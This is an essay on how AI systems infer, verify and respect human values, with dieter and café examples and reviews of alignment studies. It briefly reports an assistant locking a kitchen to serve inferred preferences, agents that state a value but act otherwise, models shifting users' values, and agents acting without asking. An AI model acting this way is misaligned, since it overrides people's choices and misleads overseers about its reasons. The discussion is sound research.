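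Looking inside a person's head might help to identify their values, but what is found there also has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice and Bob at the end of a poker hand. Alice has a strong hand that only four tens would beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which means that they compare cards and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has them. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's brain might tell them apart, but only by knowing which part of it represents the cards and which represents Bob's mood.

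### Normative assumptions that people share

A normative assumption is a premise about what counts as a person's true values or as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", but they don't think it makes inferring values hopeless. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. If researchers could identify a small set of these, they might be able to infer people's values from data.

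One candidate assumption is that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this assumption may avoid the problem, even though a general preference for simplicity does not. An assistant that used it would give more weight to decisions a person had thought about for longer. The dieter's shopping list, written on Sunday afternoon, would count for more than the slice of cake she ate at ten at night.

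Economists who estimate preferences need other assumptions even when they assume people are rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to get a unique answer. Suppose there are ten situations with three possible actions in each. There are then 30 unknown rewards, but people's choices provide only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each situation add up to 1. If the economist fixes the reward of one action in every situation, 20 unknowns remain, and the 20 numbers are enough to determine them. For the dieter, that might mean setting the reward for going without cake at zero every evening. If going without is in fact much worse after a hard day, the economist will wrongly conclude that the dieter enjoys cake more on those evenings.

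*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a way to learn how people's choices depend on their goals by studying people whose goals are already known. In a game with points, for example, the experimenter knows what the players want and can see how they fall short. This replaces a guess about human error with evidence, but it assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when deciding whether to eat cake as they do when playing for points.

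The assumed model of behaviour doesn't have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far people's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. Knowing these margins matters because, they think, no simple model could fully capture how human preferences lead to behaviour.

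Whether the assumptions are still the designer's depends on how strong they are. Almost everybody accepts that people don't generally choose whatever is worst for them. A designer who builds this in can rule out that the dieter is anti-rational without imposing anything she would dispute. But this doesn't settle whether she loves cake or is weak-willed. To decide that, the designer needs a stronger assumption, such as that people's calm plans reveal their values better than what they do when tired. Most people would probably accept this about the cake, but fewer would accept it about a man who plans every morning to work until midnight and every evening goes home early to see his children, because his impulse may be wiser than his plan. The assumptions that almost everybody shares are therefore too weak to settle many disputed cases, and the stronger ones a designer adds may be the designer's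 own.

The designer could ask the dieter which of her choices she regards as mistakes, so that the dieter rather than the designer supplies the assumption. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

Even a correct inference could lead to unwelcome help. If the dieter really is weak-willed, the assistant would increase her own reward by locking the kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot designed only to serve a person's preferences would take control away from anyone who makes mistakes.

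### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Suppose two guests at a party both refuse cake. One has diabetes, and the other wants to leave enough for a friend who is coming later. Their recorded preferences would be the same. If the host then brings out a sugar-free cake, the first guest may accept it, while the second will still want to know whether there is enough for the friend. A system that has only a record of people's past preferences can easily go wrong when they get a new option.

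Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI. Its supporters treat human behaviour as a roughly successful attempt to satisfy preferences, and rationality as satisfying them as well as possible. They then build AI to satisfy one person's preferences, or the combined preferences of many. One of the main objections Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, many of which involve thick concepts such as health or helpfulness. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly holds that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a person's preferences rather than the values that produced them.

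Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to representing preferences as a single number. The usual kind of reward depends only on the present situation and action, so it can't easily express the value of keeping a promise. If a dieter has promised her daughter not to eat cake until Saturday, refusing it on Friday is worth more than refusing it on an ordinary evening. A program can capture this only if its description of Friday includes the promise. A single number also can't represent a hard choice, a point Wang made too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom.

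They propose modelling a decision in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options by each value separately. At a colleague's birthday party, the dieter might rank cake first for pleasure and friendliness, and last for health. Next, she weighs these values against one another in that context, which may or may not produce an overall ranking. Finally, she acts. This model keeps her values distinct and shows at which stage she trades them off.

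The model describes people better than a single reward does, but it makes inference harder because an observer must use the same choice about cake to infer several evaluations and how the dieter weighs them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not provide enough information, and suggest using what language models have learned about the meanings of words. A language model has probably learned that cake is relevant to health and friendliness, but the meanings of the words don't determine how much weight the dieter gives to each.

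They propose that AI assistants follow standards suited to their role, as a good human assistant would, instead of aiming at preferences. Everyone with a stake in those standards would negotiate them. A shopping assistant, for example, might remind the dieter once of her diet and then buy what she asks for. The proposal is sensible, and it doesn't require anyone to discover her true reward. But the values come from agreement rather than inference, so somebody has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if the participants can't agree.

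### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions, often leaves the word "values" unexplained. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't identify a specific group of people whose values an AI system should follow.

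The figure for preferences is more reliable than the figure for definitions. Two people annotated each paper, and they agreed about 85% of the time on whether it treated values as preferences or principles, but about 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.22 for the question about definitions. Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, but the annotators evidently found it hard to say what counts as a definition.

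The sample probably makes the field look more reliant on preferences than it is. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, all closely connected with training models on human feedback, and collected work that cited them. Research that began elsewhere, such as in philosophy, was less likely to be included. Defining values may also be unnecessary in a paper about making such training cheaper.

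Some papers in the sample made claims that needed a definition. In one, quoted by Smart and colleagues, researchers claimed that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supplied enough feedback. The feedback could come from people with any ethical views, but turning it into a reward requires an assumption about how people's answers relate to their values. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, more feedback can't replace that assumption. In another paper, the researchers described their result more precisely. They wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

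### The moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values and offers a way to collect values that fit the definition. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it treats values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend might want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value on this definition, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

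They tried their method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that somebody might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

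GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider when it answers. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could correct. One card about honesty describes noticing how one's words could be misinterpreted and inviting the other person to share their view. The interviews produced a card for 97% of the participants.

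To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other important values. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

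Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Each value passes part of its score to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose people judge A wiser than B and C, and D wiser than A. A has been judged wiser than two values, and D than only one. Let each value start with 0.15 and pass on 85% of its score. B and C have 0.15 each, A has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 ≈ 0.41, and D has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 ≈ 0.49. D comes first because the people who judged A wiser than B and C support D indirectly. The researchers hoped that this method would help the values of people with relevant experience to rise, and they found one such case. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top as more participants' judgements came in. When the researchers counted only direct votes, it slipped slightly.

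About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. People who had begun with ideological statements were as likely as anyone else to say that the values they submitted expressed what they cared about. This is some evidence that GPT-4 had not talked them out of their convictions.

The agreement is impressive for a subject like abortion, but it concerns how a chatbot should advise one girl. People who disagree about whether abortion should be legal can agree that the chatbot should help her think and find support. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts have no balancing value and are about who wins. A and B's conflict over the flat is probably one of them. A participant could invent a value that respects both need and time spent waiting, but the council would still have to decide who gets the flat.

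The method also gives the designers considerable influence. They chose what counts as a value and what "wiser" means, and they told GPT-4 to write stories that made the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result and that a convincing story might sway people. The designers could test for this by showing some participants a story in which the person moves the other way. If these participants also said the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

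Even so, a moral graph is more transparent than a reward inferred from behaviour, because anyone who dislikes one of its values can trace it back to the interviews and votes it came from. Edelman and Zhi-Xuan have since co-written *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which advocates "thick models of value" for institutions as well as AI.

### What people would want on reflection

People's current values reflect their ignorance and prejudices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a powerful AI system should instead follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". In the definition that Klingefjord and colleagues quote, this is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would act on these idealised wishes only where they agree.

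The idea is attractive because people do defer to better-informed versions of themselves. If the dieter doesn't know that she is close to developing diabetes, an assistant that does might reasonably guess what she would want if she found out. Her present wish for cake depends on a false belief about its effects, and she would probably agree that the belief should be corrected.

Longer reflection is less straightforward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* that different ways of idealising a person may give different answers, and that it is hard to see what would make one of them correct. Suppose one simulated version of the dieter spends a month talking to people with diabetes, and another spends a month with people who are dying and wish they had enjoyed themselves more. Both now know more than she does, but the first gives up cake and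 the second eats it without guilt. The designer could give each version both experiences, but their order and length might also affect the answer. After a thousand years of reflection, a simulated dieter may have so little in common with the real one that it is unclear why her opinion about cake should count.

Yudkowsky's definition partly anticipates this, because it says that the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish. The dieter could choose how the system idealises her, but she would choose with her current values and knowledge, which were supposed to need improving. If an idealised version of her chose instead, someone would first have to decide how to produce that version. Carlsmith thinks that people may at some point have to decide which kinds of reflection to trust, instead of hoping to discover which ones are trustworthy.

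Requiring agreement gives some protection. Suppose a system simulates 100 different ways for the dieter to reflect. In 97 of them she wants her blood sugar tested, and in 55 she wants to give up cake. The system could suggest the test with some confidence and leave the decision about cake to her. It would still matter who chose the 100 ways and how much agreement they required, but small changes to the list would be unlikely to affect the advice about the test. The method is therefore most useful where people mainly lack information. It gives no answer where they would still disagree after learning everything relevant, as A and B might.

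### What a machine would need to find moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a machine might discover that a child's illness outweighs seven years of waiting, much as it might discover a mathematical theorem. The answer would then not depend on the designer's values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because it is about inferring one person's values from behaviour.

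The machine would still need a method, however, and the usual methods for learning facts don't obviously apply. A reasoner who follows the rules of probability updates a belief by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Medical records can show that B's child is ill. But those records seem equally likely whether or not illness outweighs waiting, so the ratio is 1 and the machine's odds that illness outweighs waiting don't change.

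The machine could treat people's considered judgements as evidence. Suppose it consults ten thoughtful people independently, and seven say that B should have the flat. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)⁷⁻³ ≈ 5.1, and starting from even odds, the machine should put the probability that the seven are right at about 84%. If a shared prejudice means that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the same votes should put it at about 16%. The votes don't show which figure is correct, and, as with the dieter and the reversed planner, the opposite assumption about people's reliability reverses the conclusion.

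A realist can reply that every kind of inquiry starts from assumptions. For example, people trust their eyes before they have proof that eyes are reliable. But they can check what they see by touching it or by predicting what they will see next, and moral judgements have fewer such checks. Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects realism, argues that natural selection strongly influenced what people value, favouring attitudes that helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true. Realists answer that evolution also produced the ability to do mathematics, which people now use to discover truths that never helped anyone to reproduce.

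Some realists think that moral facts are natural facts, for example about what makes people's lives go well. A machine could then measure them. But its designer would first have to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and a designer who chose life satisfaction would get different answers from one who chose health. This choice can matter a lot, as it did with the hospital program that predicted costs when its users wanted to know about need.

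Most moral philosophers, whether or not they are realists, use reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of correcting principles and judgements against each other. A machine could probably do this faster than a person, and notice more contradictions. It would still need initial judgements and a rule for which to give up when they conflict. Suppose it begins 80% confident that a sick child should come first and 70% confident that nobody should jump a queue. When the two conflict over who gets the flat, it gives up the second. If it had learned from people on the waiting list and begun with the figures reversed, it would have given up the first and been just as consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe reflective equilibrium as one of several proposals that remain underdefined and disputed.

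Agreement between machines with very different starting points would be better evidence of moral facts than the consistency of one machine. Researchers could train systems on texts from different cultures and periods, let each revise its views, and see whether they converge. Today's models were trained on much of the same material, so their agreement would show little. Convergence might also come from something all human writers share, such as a fear of pain, rather than from moral facts. An anti-realist could accept that explanation, but a realist might reasonably become more confident that moral facts exist.

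People would also have to decide when to believe the machine. The council would learn nothing if it accepted only the conclusions it already agreed with, but accepting everything would leave it unprotected against a machine with bad starting points. It could instead adopt a conclusion because it found the machine's argument convincing, without having to trust that the machine has access to moral facts. People have sometimes changed their minds about slavery or the treatment of animals after hearing reasons they could examine for themselves, and a machine might supply such reasons.

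### What anti-realists should say

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think or feel. Some hold that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. Others hold that moral statements express attitudes and don't describe anything, and error theorists hold that all moral statements are false.

Machines could still help with moral questions on any of these views. If what the dieter ought to do depends on her own commitments, a machine could find that two of them conflict, or that one depends on a mistake about diabetes. It could show the council that its policy on sick children doesn't fit its policy on waiting time. A machine might make such discoveries better than any person could. But they always start from somebody's attitudes, so on this view there is nothing for the machine to find that would settle *w* for people whose attitudes fundamentally differ.

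Even if no values are objectively correct, as anti-realists hold, it doesn't follow that designers have no right to impose theirs and should let each user decide. That conclusion may be right, but "designers should respect users' values" is itself a value judgement, so it would not be objectively correct either. An anti-realist can still hold it firmly, as most people hold their commitments to their children without first proving them. To defend it to a designer who disagreed, they would have to appeal to something the designer already cares about, such as having other software makers respect the designer's own values.

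## Checking a person's values instead of replacing them

Designers who want a system to respect its users' values need a way to tell whether it does. Suppose a flood closes a café for a month. Customers donate $6,000 for its three workers, and the owner asks an AI assistant to divide the money. She gives it these figures:

| | Wages lost | Urgent unpaid bills |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | $3,000 | $1,000 |
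| Tom | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Wei | $1,000 | $4,000 |

The assistant could replace everyone's lost wages, pay everyone's urgent bills, or give each worker $2,000. Each plan costs $6,000. Wei gets $1,000 under the wages plan, $4,000 under the bills plan and $2,000 under the equal plan. Nothing in the table shows which plan is fairest.

### The test

An assistant verifies the owner's values if it checks the division against them. It substitutes other values if it decides by those it brought with it. With the facts held fixed, a system that verifies should meet two conditions:

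- The decision changes if the person's values change in a way that matters to the case.
- The decision stays the same if only the designer's values change.

This is an analytical test. It says what the distinction consists in, and it isn't an experimental finding.

Suppose the owner thinks urgent bills should come first, and the assistant gives Wei $4,000. This matches her view, but an assistant that always puts bills first would have done the same. To find out whether it was following her values, she would need to know what it would have done for an owner who wanted to replace lost wages. If Wei would still have got $4,000, the assistant was substituting its own priority for the owner's, and she happened to share it.

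An assistant can also respond to the owner's values and still partly replace them with its designer's. Suppose it gives her preferred plan 80% of the weight and its designer's preferred plan 20%. If the designer prefers equal shares, Wei gets 0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $3,600. If the designer prefers replacing wages, Wei gets 0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $3,400. The owner's values are the same in both cases, so the $200 difference comes entirely from the designer.

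As one rough test of whether a designer's values affect the result, the owner could give the same written instruction to assistants from three developers. If all three divide the fund differently, something besides her instruction is affecting at least two of them. A direct test would require changing a designer's values and running the system again, which nobody can do.

The test measures changes in decisions because agreement alone can mislead. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 scenarios in which an AI agent can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the user could recover a deleted file. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally also wrote a crude rule based mostly on risky words. It agreed with the human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models,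 yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. These pairs vary only the circumstances, but researchers could build similar pairs that vary the user's values.

A decision can pass the test and still be bad. If the owner wanted to leave Tom out because of his religion, an assistant that refused would be replacing the owner's values with its own, and most people would be glad it did. The test also doesn't settle whose values count. Rosa, Tom and Wei have to live with how the money is divided, and the customers gave it. If the workers had agreed to share equally, an assistant that checked only the owner's values would override theirs.

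### What a system needs in order to pass

An assistant that guesses the café owner's values from its own draft, and then compares the draft with the guess, will always find a match. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a system's internal record can be insufficient to certify that it has kept to its goal, so the missing standard has to come from outside that record. A note that the owner wrote before opening the assistant would serve as that standard.

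She also needs to see the steps that depend on values. "Bills first" doesn't settle whether a credit card bill is urgent, or whether Wei's savings should count against him. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region. One person defends it because of the jobs it brings and another opposes it because of the pollution, yet both appeal to the good of the community. If the assistant tells her only that it "prioritised need", she can't judge whether she would accept how it did so.

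A person can also accept a recommendation while rejecting the reason for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two experimentally. Its 121 participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. For each of eight dilemmas, the researchers prepared four replies, pairing each of two recommendations with each of two competing values. The distinction would matter to the owner later. If she approves a payment to Wei because of his rent, but the assistant made it because he is the newest employee, they will disagree when the newest employee has no rent to pay.

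The reasons an assistant gives must also be the ones that determine what it does. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate apps and websites through their ordinary screens. When researchers told the agents to follow a value such as sustainability, the agents mentioned it, looked for products that fitted it and described the trade-offs. But they still tended to choose whatever was convenient and easy to justify, such as a discounted item already in view. Without instructions about values, they favoured low prices and good ratings.

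The assistant should ask the owner before it acts if the answer would change the result. It can check this by calculating the division under each plausible view. If every worker had lost $2,000 and owed $2,000, all three plans would give the same division and asking would waste the owner's time. Here Wei's share varies by $3,000, so the assistant should ask. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives another reason to return important decisions to people, who have less agency when they are no longer the ultimate source of their own actions. In its tests, a user asks a model to make a major life decision, promises to act on the answer and argues that the model should decide, for example because the user is under stress. The researchers added these arguments because the models in early trials consistently left the decision to the user.

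The café owner's answer should be her own, and she should be able to revise it. Tzeng and Dignum point out that people make short-term compromises without giving up their values. In their example, an employee who values honesty withholds information from a client during a negotiation at a manager's request. An assistant that learned only from that negotiation might conclude that the employee no longer cares about honesty. The owner could pay the most urgent $1,000 of each worker's bills now and decide about the other $3,000 next week. Every plan gives each worker at least $1,000, so this first payment doesn't commit her to any particular plan.

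### Value alignment verification

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a "driver's test" for a robot's values. They represent a person's values as a score, *R*(*s*) = **w** · φ(*s*), where φ(*s*) is a list of measurable features of a situation *s* and **w** is the list of weights the person gives them. The robot chooses the best action by its own weights, **w**′. They define it as aligned if every action it might choose is also best by the person's weights. The two sets of weights can therefore differ.

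The test compares each action that is best by the person's weights with each worse alternative. Each comparison gives a list **d** of differences in the features that the two actions would lead to over time. The robot, with weights **w**′, passes if **d** · **w**′ > 0 for every comparison, meaning that it also scores the better action higher. Many comparisons are redundant, and a standard calculation removes them. The inequality is strict because otherwise a robot that scored everything zero could pass, although it would have no reason to prefer the right action.

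For the café, suppose there are two features, dollars of urgent bills paid and dollars of lost wages replaced, and the owner gives bills three times the weight. Suppose also that any ratio between 2 and 4 leads to the same best division as hers in every case that could come up. Two questions are then enough to test an assistant. Would it rather pay $100 of bills or replace $200 of wages? What if it could replace $400 of wages? An assistant with a ratio of 3 picks the bills and then the wages, and passes. One with a ratio of 1 wrongly picks the wages in the $200 question, and one with a ratio of 5 wrongly picks the bills in the $400 question.

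For people who can't state their weights, Brown and colleagues use a program that asks them to compare pairs of outcomes and builds the test from their answers. In a driving simulation with an artificial "person" whose values the researchers knew, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

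The method assumes that the robot follows a consistent scoring rule and that the robot and the person describe situations by the same features. If the owner cares that Tom covered everybody's shifts last winter, and the assistant has no feature for that, the test will contain no question about it. The method also takes the person's preferences as the standard, which is a normative assumption. If a tester can observe only the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts correctly once may act differently the next time in the same situation.

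The assumption of consistency is especially doubtful for current AI agents. All ten models that Pochampally tested stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out a task with software tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) similarly reports that an agent can show quite different values from the language model it runs on. An assistant might therefore answer both café questions correctly in a chat and still send the wrong payments, so a useful test would have to include tasks for it to carry out.

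### Classifiers that take values as an input

Another method is to write the values down and give them to the program with each case. Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values*, did this for a program that detects sexism. For each of 19 categories of sexist content, they wrote one value under which the content counts as sexist and an opposing value under which it does not. For role stereotyping, the first value was that men and women are equally capable in any role, and the second was that biology makes some roles more suitable for women. The program had to label the same sentence "sexist" under the first value, "non-sexist" under the second, and "not applicable" under an unrelated one.

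No suitable training data existed, so Bang and colleagues used OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta, to write examples, and trained much smaller models on them. The best of these labelled 74.1% of 17,720 test items correctly, compared with 55.2% for OPT-175B itself and about 33.5% for guessing.

The task directly rewards a program for changing its verdict when the person's values change, but it does less to keep out the designer's values. The researchers assigned the test labels by a general rule, so every sentence in the role-stereotyping category counted as non-sexist under the opposing value, though someone who held that value might still find a particular sentence sexist. The program therefore learned an interpretation of each value that came from the researchers and the model that wrote the examples. Even so, users can read and replace a value written in one sentence, which they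 couldn't do with the values in Delphi's 1.7 million training judgements.

### Moral advisers

In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" to help people with moral decisions more generally. They modelled it on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is fully informed, dispassionate and consistent. Roderick Firth's original ideal observer gives everyone the same verdict, but Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would take account of the user's own principles and work out what they imply. If the café owner put urgent bills first, the advisor might discover that Wei's landlord accepts instalments and recommend sending him less for now.

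An adviser of this kind should respond to changes in the owner's values. But it would interpret her principles without showing her how, and she might simply do what it recommended. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers thought such proposals left the user too passive. They preferred a Socratic assistant that would ask questions and point out vague terms, contradictions and factual mistakes, but leave the conclusion to the user. It might ask the owner whether she would still put bills first if Rosa owed little only because she had been careful with money.

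The Socratic assistant has less control over the verdict than an ideal observer, but it can still influence what the owner considers. A question about Rosa's thrift may lead the owner to reward thrift, while a question about Wei's children would probably favour Wei. Either question could be fair, and the owner may not notice that the assistant chose between them.

### Whether a neutral conversation leaves values alone

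In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a roughly Socratic assistant affects people's values. They asked 200 American adults to advise people in three real dilemmas. In one, somebody had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner liked their current city. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each dilemma.

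For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote values or recommend a decision, and the instructions mentioned no particular values. Participants faced the first and third dilemmas without AI, so the researchers could measure their values before the conversation and again one task later.

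Participants who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than participants who had read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a measure built from six-point ratings, with effect sizes (*d*) of 0.37 to 0.51. It came mainly from "self-enhancement", a group of values that includes achievement and power, and had almost disappeared by the third dilemma. Participants' ratings of the assistant did not predict how much their values changed.

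The experiment had no group that talked to another person, so it can't show whether the models' emphasis caused the shift or any conversation would have. The cause hardly matters to the owner, because she will make the payments right after the conversation, when the effect is strongest. She couldn't easily detect the shift by asking a second assistant, since all three models moved people in much the same direction. As a simple precaution, she could write down her view before the conversation and, if nobody's rent is due sooner, wait until the next day to confirm the division.

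People often have no view until somebody explains the options, so insisting on a completely uninfluenced answer would go too far. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples, and in 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation.

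The researchers also tested shopping assistants on simulated customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all of a customer's preferences from the start. When the customers knew few of their own preferences at first, they got the right item only 27.6% of the time after five rounds of conversation. Asking more questions wouldn't have solved this, because the simulated customers couldn't answer questions about features they didn't understand.

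These results show that explanations help people answer, but not that the answers are free of the assistant's influence. In the sweater study, any written preference counted as a success. In the simulation, each customer had a target item from the start, so a good explanation could only reveal what the customer wanted. The café owner may not already have an answer about Rosa and Wei. It is more realistic to require that equally accurate explanations lead her to the same answer. If she prefers whichever plan the assistant describes last, the order has influenced her choice.

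### Value-judgement distortion in real conversations

Many users don't want help with their values and ask the assistant for a verdict instead. *Who's in Charge?* estimates how often this happens. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements to the assistant and its values could override theirs. Their scale runs from conversations where the assistant helps users clarify their own values to those where users systematically hand over their moral judgement.

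Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure for a large chatbot, that would mean 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. The risk depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

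These figures measure opportunities for distortion. The researchers found no conversation in which a user's value judgement had clearly become distorted, but they could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. Somebody who left a partner because Claude called him toxic might regret it a year later, or never. Deferring to an assistant can also be reasonable, as can deferring to a trusted friend. The estimates also depend on Claude's classifications, although more than 95% of these were within one level of a human rating.

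Market incentives may not correct the problem. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training an assistant on such ratings could teach it to give verdicts. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to select answers to prompts that invited disempowering replies, it did not greatly change the proportion of such replies.

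### The limits of human review

Asking a person to approve a finished decision takes less effort than asking about their values first. For example, the owner might see "Rosa $2,000, Tom $2,000, Wei $2,000" above a button marked "Approve". Margondai and colleagues conclude from the experiments they review that a person working with an AI often does worse than the better of the two would alone, and that the main cause of failure is accepting the AI's output automatically. They caution that the largest synthesis of this research mostly covers experiments from before today's language models, many of which used simple classifiers.

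The policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms and found that people largely cannot provide the required oversight. He also argued that such policies can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who signs off each case, even if that official rarely changes anything. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that it suits the decision and that people can provide the oversight the agency is counting on. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

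The owner may have clear views about fairness, but equal shares look reasonable, so nothing on the screen would prompt her to think about Wei's rent. If the assistant first asked what she wanted to achieve with the money, and only then showed her a draft, she would have to consider the question herself.

Approval can also be ambiguous. A plain "yes" settled the matter 97.5% of the time when a question from Pochampally's models simply requested permission, but much less reliably when the question also requested information. An owner's "yes" to "Shall I send the money, and should savings count?" may not tell the assistant what to do about savings.

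### Whether asking is itself a value default

The main objection to all of this is correct. A designer still has to decide when the assistant asks and how it words the question, and these decisions are value defaults too. Suppose an assistant has a probability *q* of guessing its owner's values wrongly, a wrong guess does harm *L*, and a question does harm *c* by taking her time and annoying her. The assistant should ask when *qL* > *c*. With *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, it should ask if *L* is 10, because *qL* is 3, and go ahead without asking if *L* is 2, because *qL* is 0.6. The designer can measure *q*, but no measurement shows how many interruptions are worth accepting to avoid sending $1,000 to the wrong worker.

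Existing models apply very different thresholds. In scenarios where most of Pochampally's annotators thought the agent should not simply act, GPT-OSS-20B acted 58.8% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.2%. The models in the audit of everyday tasks rarely asked about values at all. People don't supply a neutral threshold either, since Pochampally's three annotators, all computer science students, were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

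The wording of a question can matter as much as its timing. "Should Wei's rent come before everything else?" and "Should Rosa go $2,000 short because she kept up with her bills?" describe the same choice, but many owners would probably answer them differently.

One reply is to let users decide when the assistant should ask. The owner could tell it to check with her before it pays anybody, or only when a decision would leave one worker worse off than another. This is technically plausible, since three of the models Pochampally tested followed explicit rules with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. But most users will never write such a rule, so the designer's default will apply to them.

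A default about when to ask is at least easier to correct than a default about the answer. An owner who gets too many questions notices and can tell the assistant to stop, while one who gets too few may never learn that there was a choice. That is a good reason to lean towards asking when the money would be hard to recover, but not about every minor decision, because people who are asked too often may start to approve everything.

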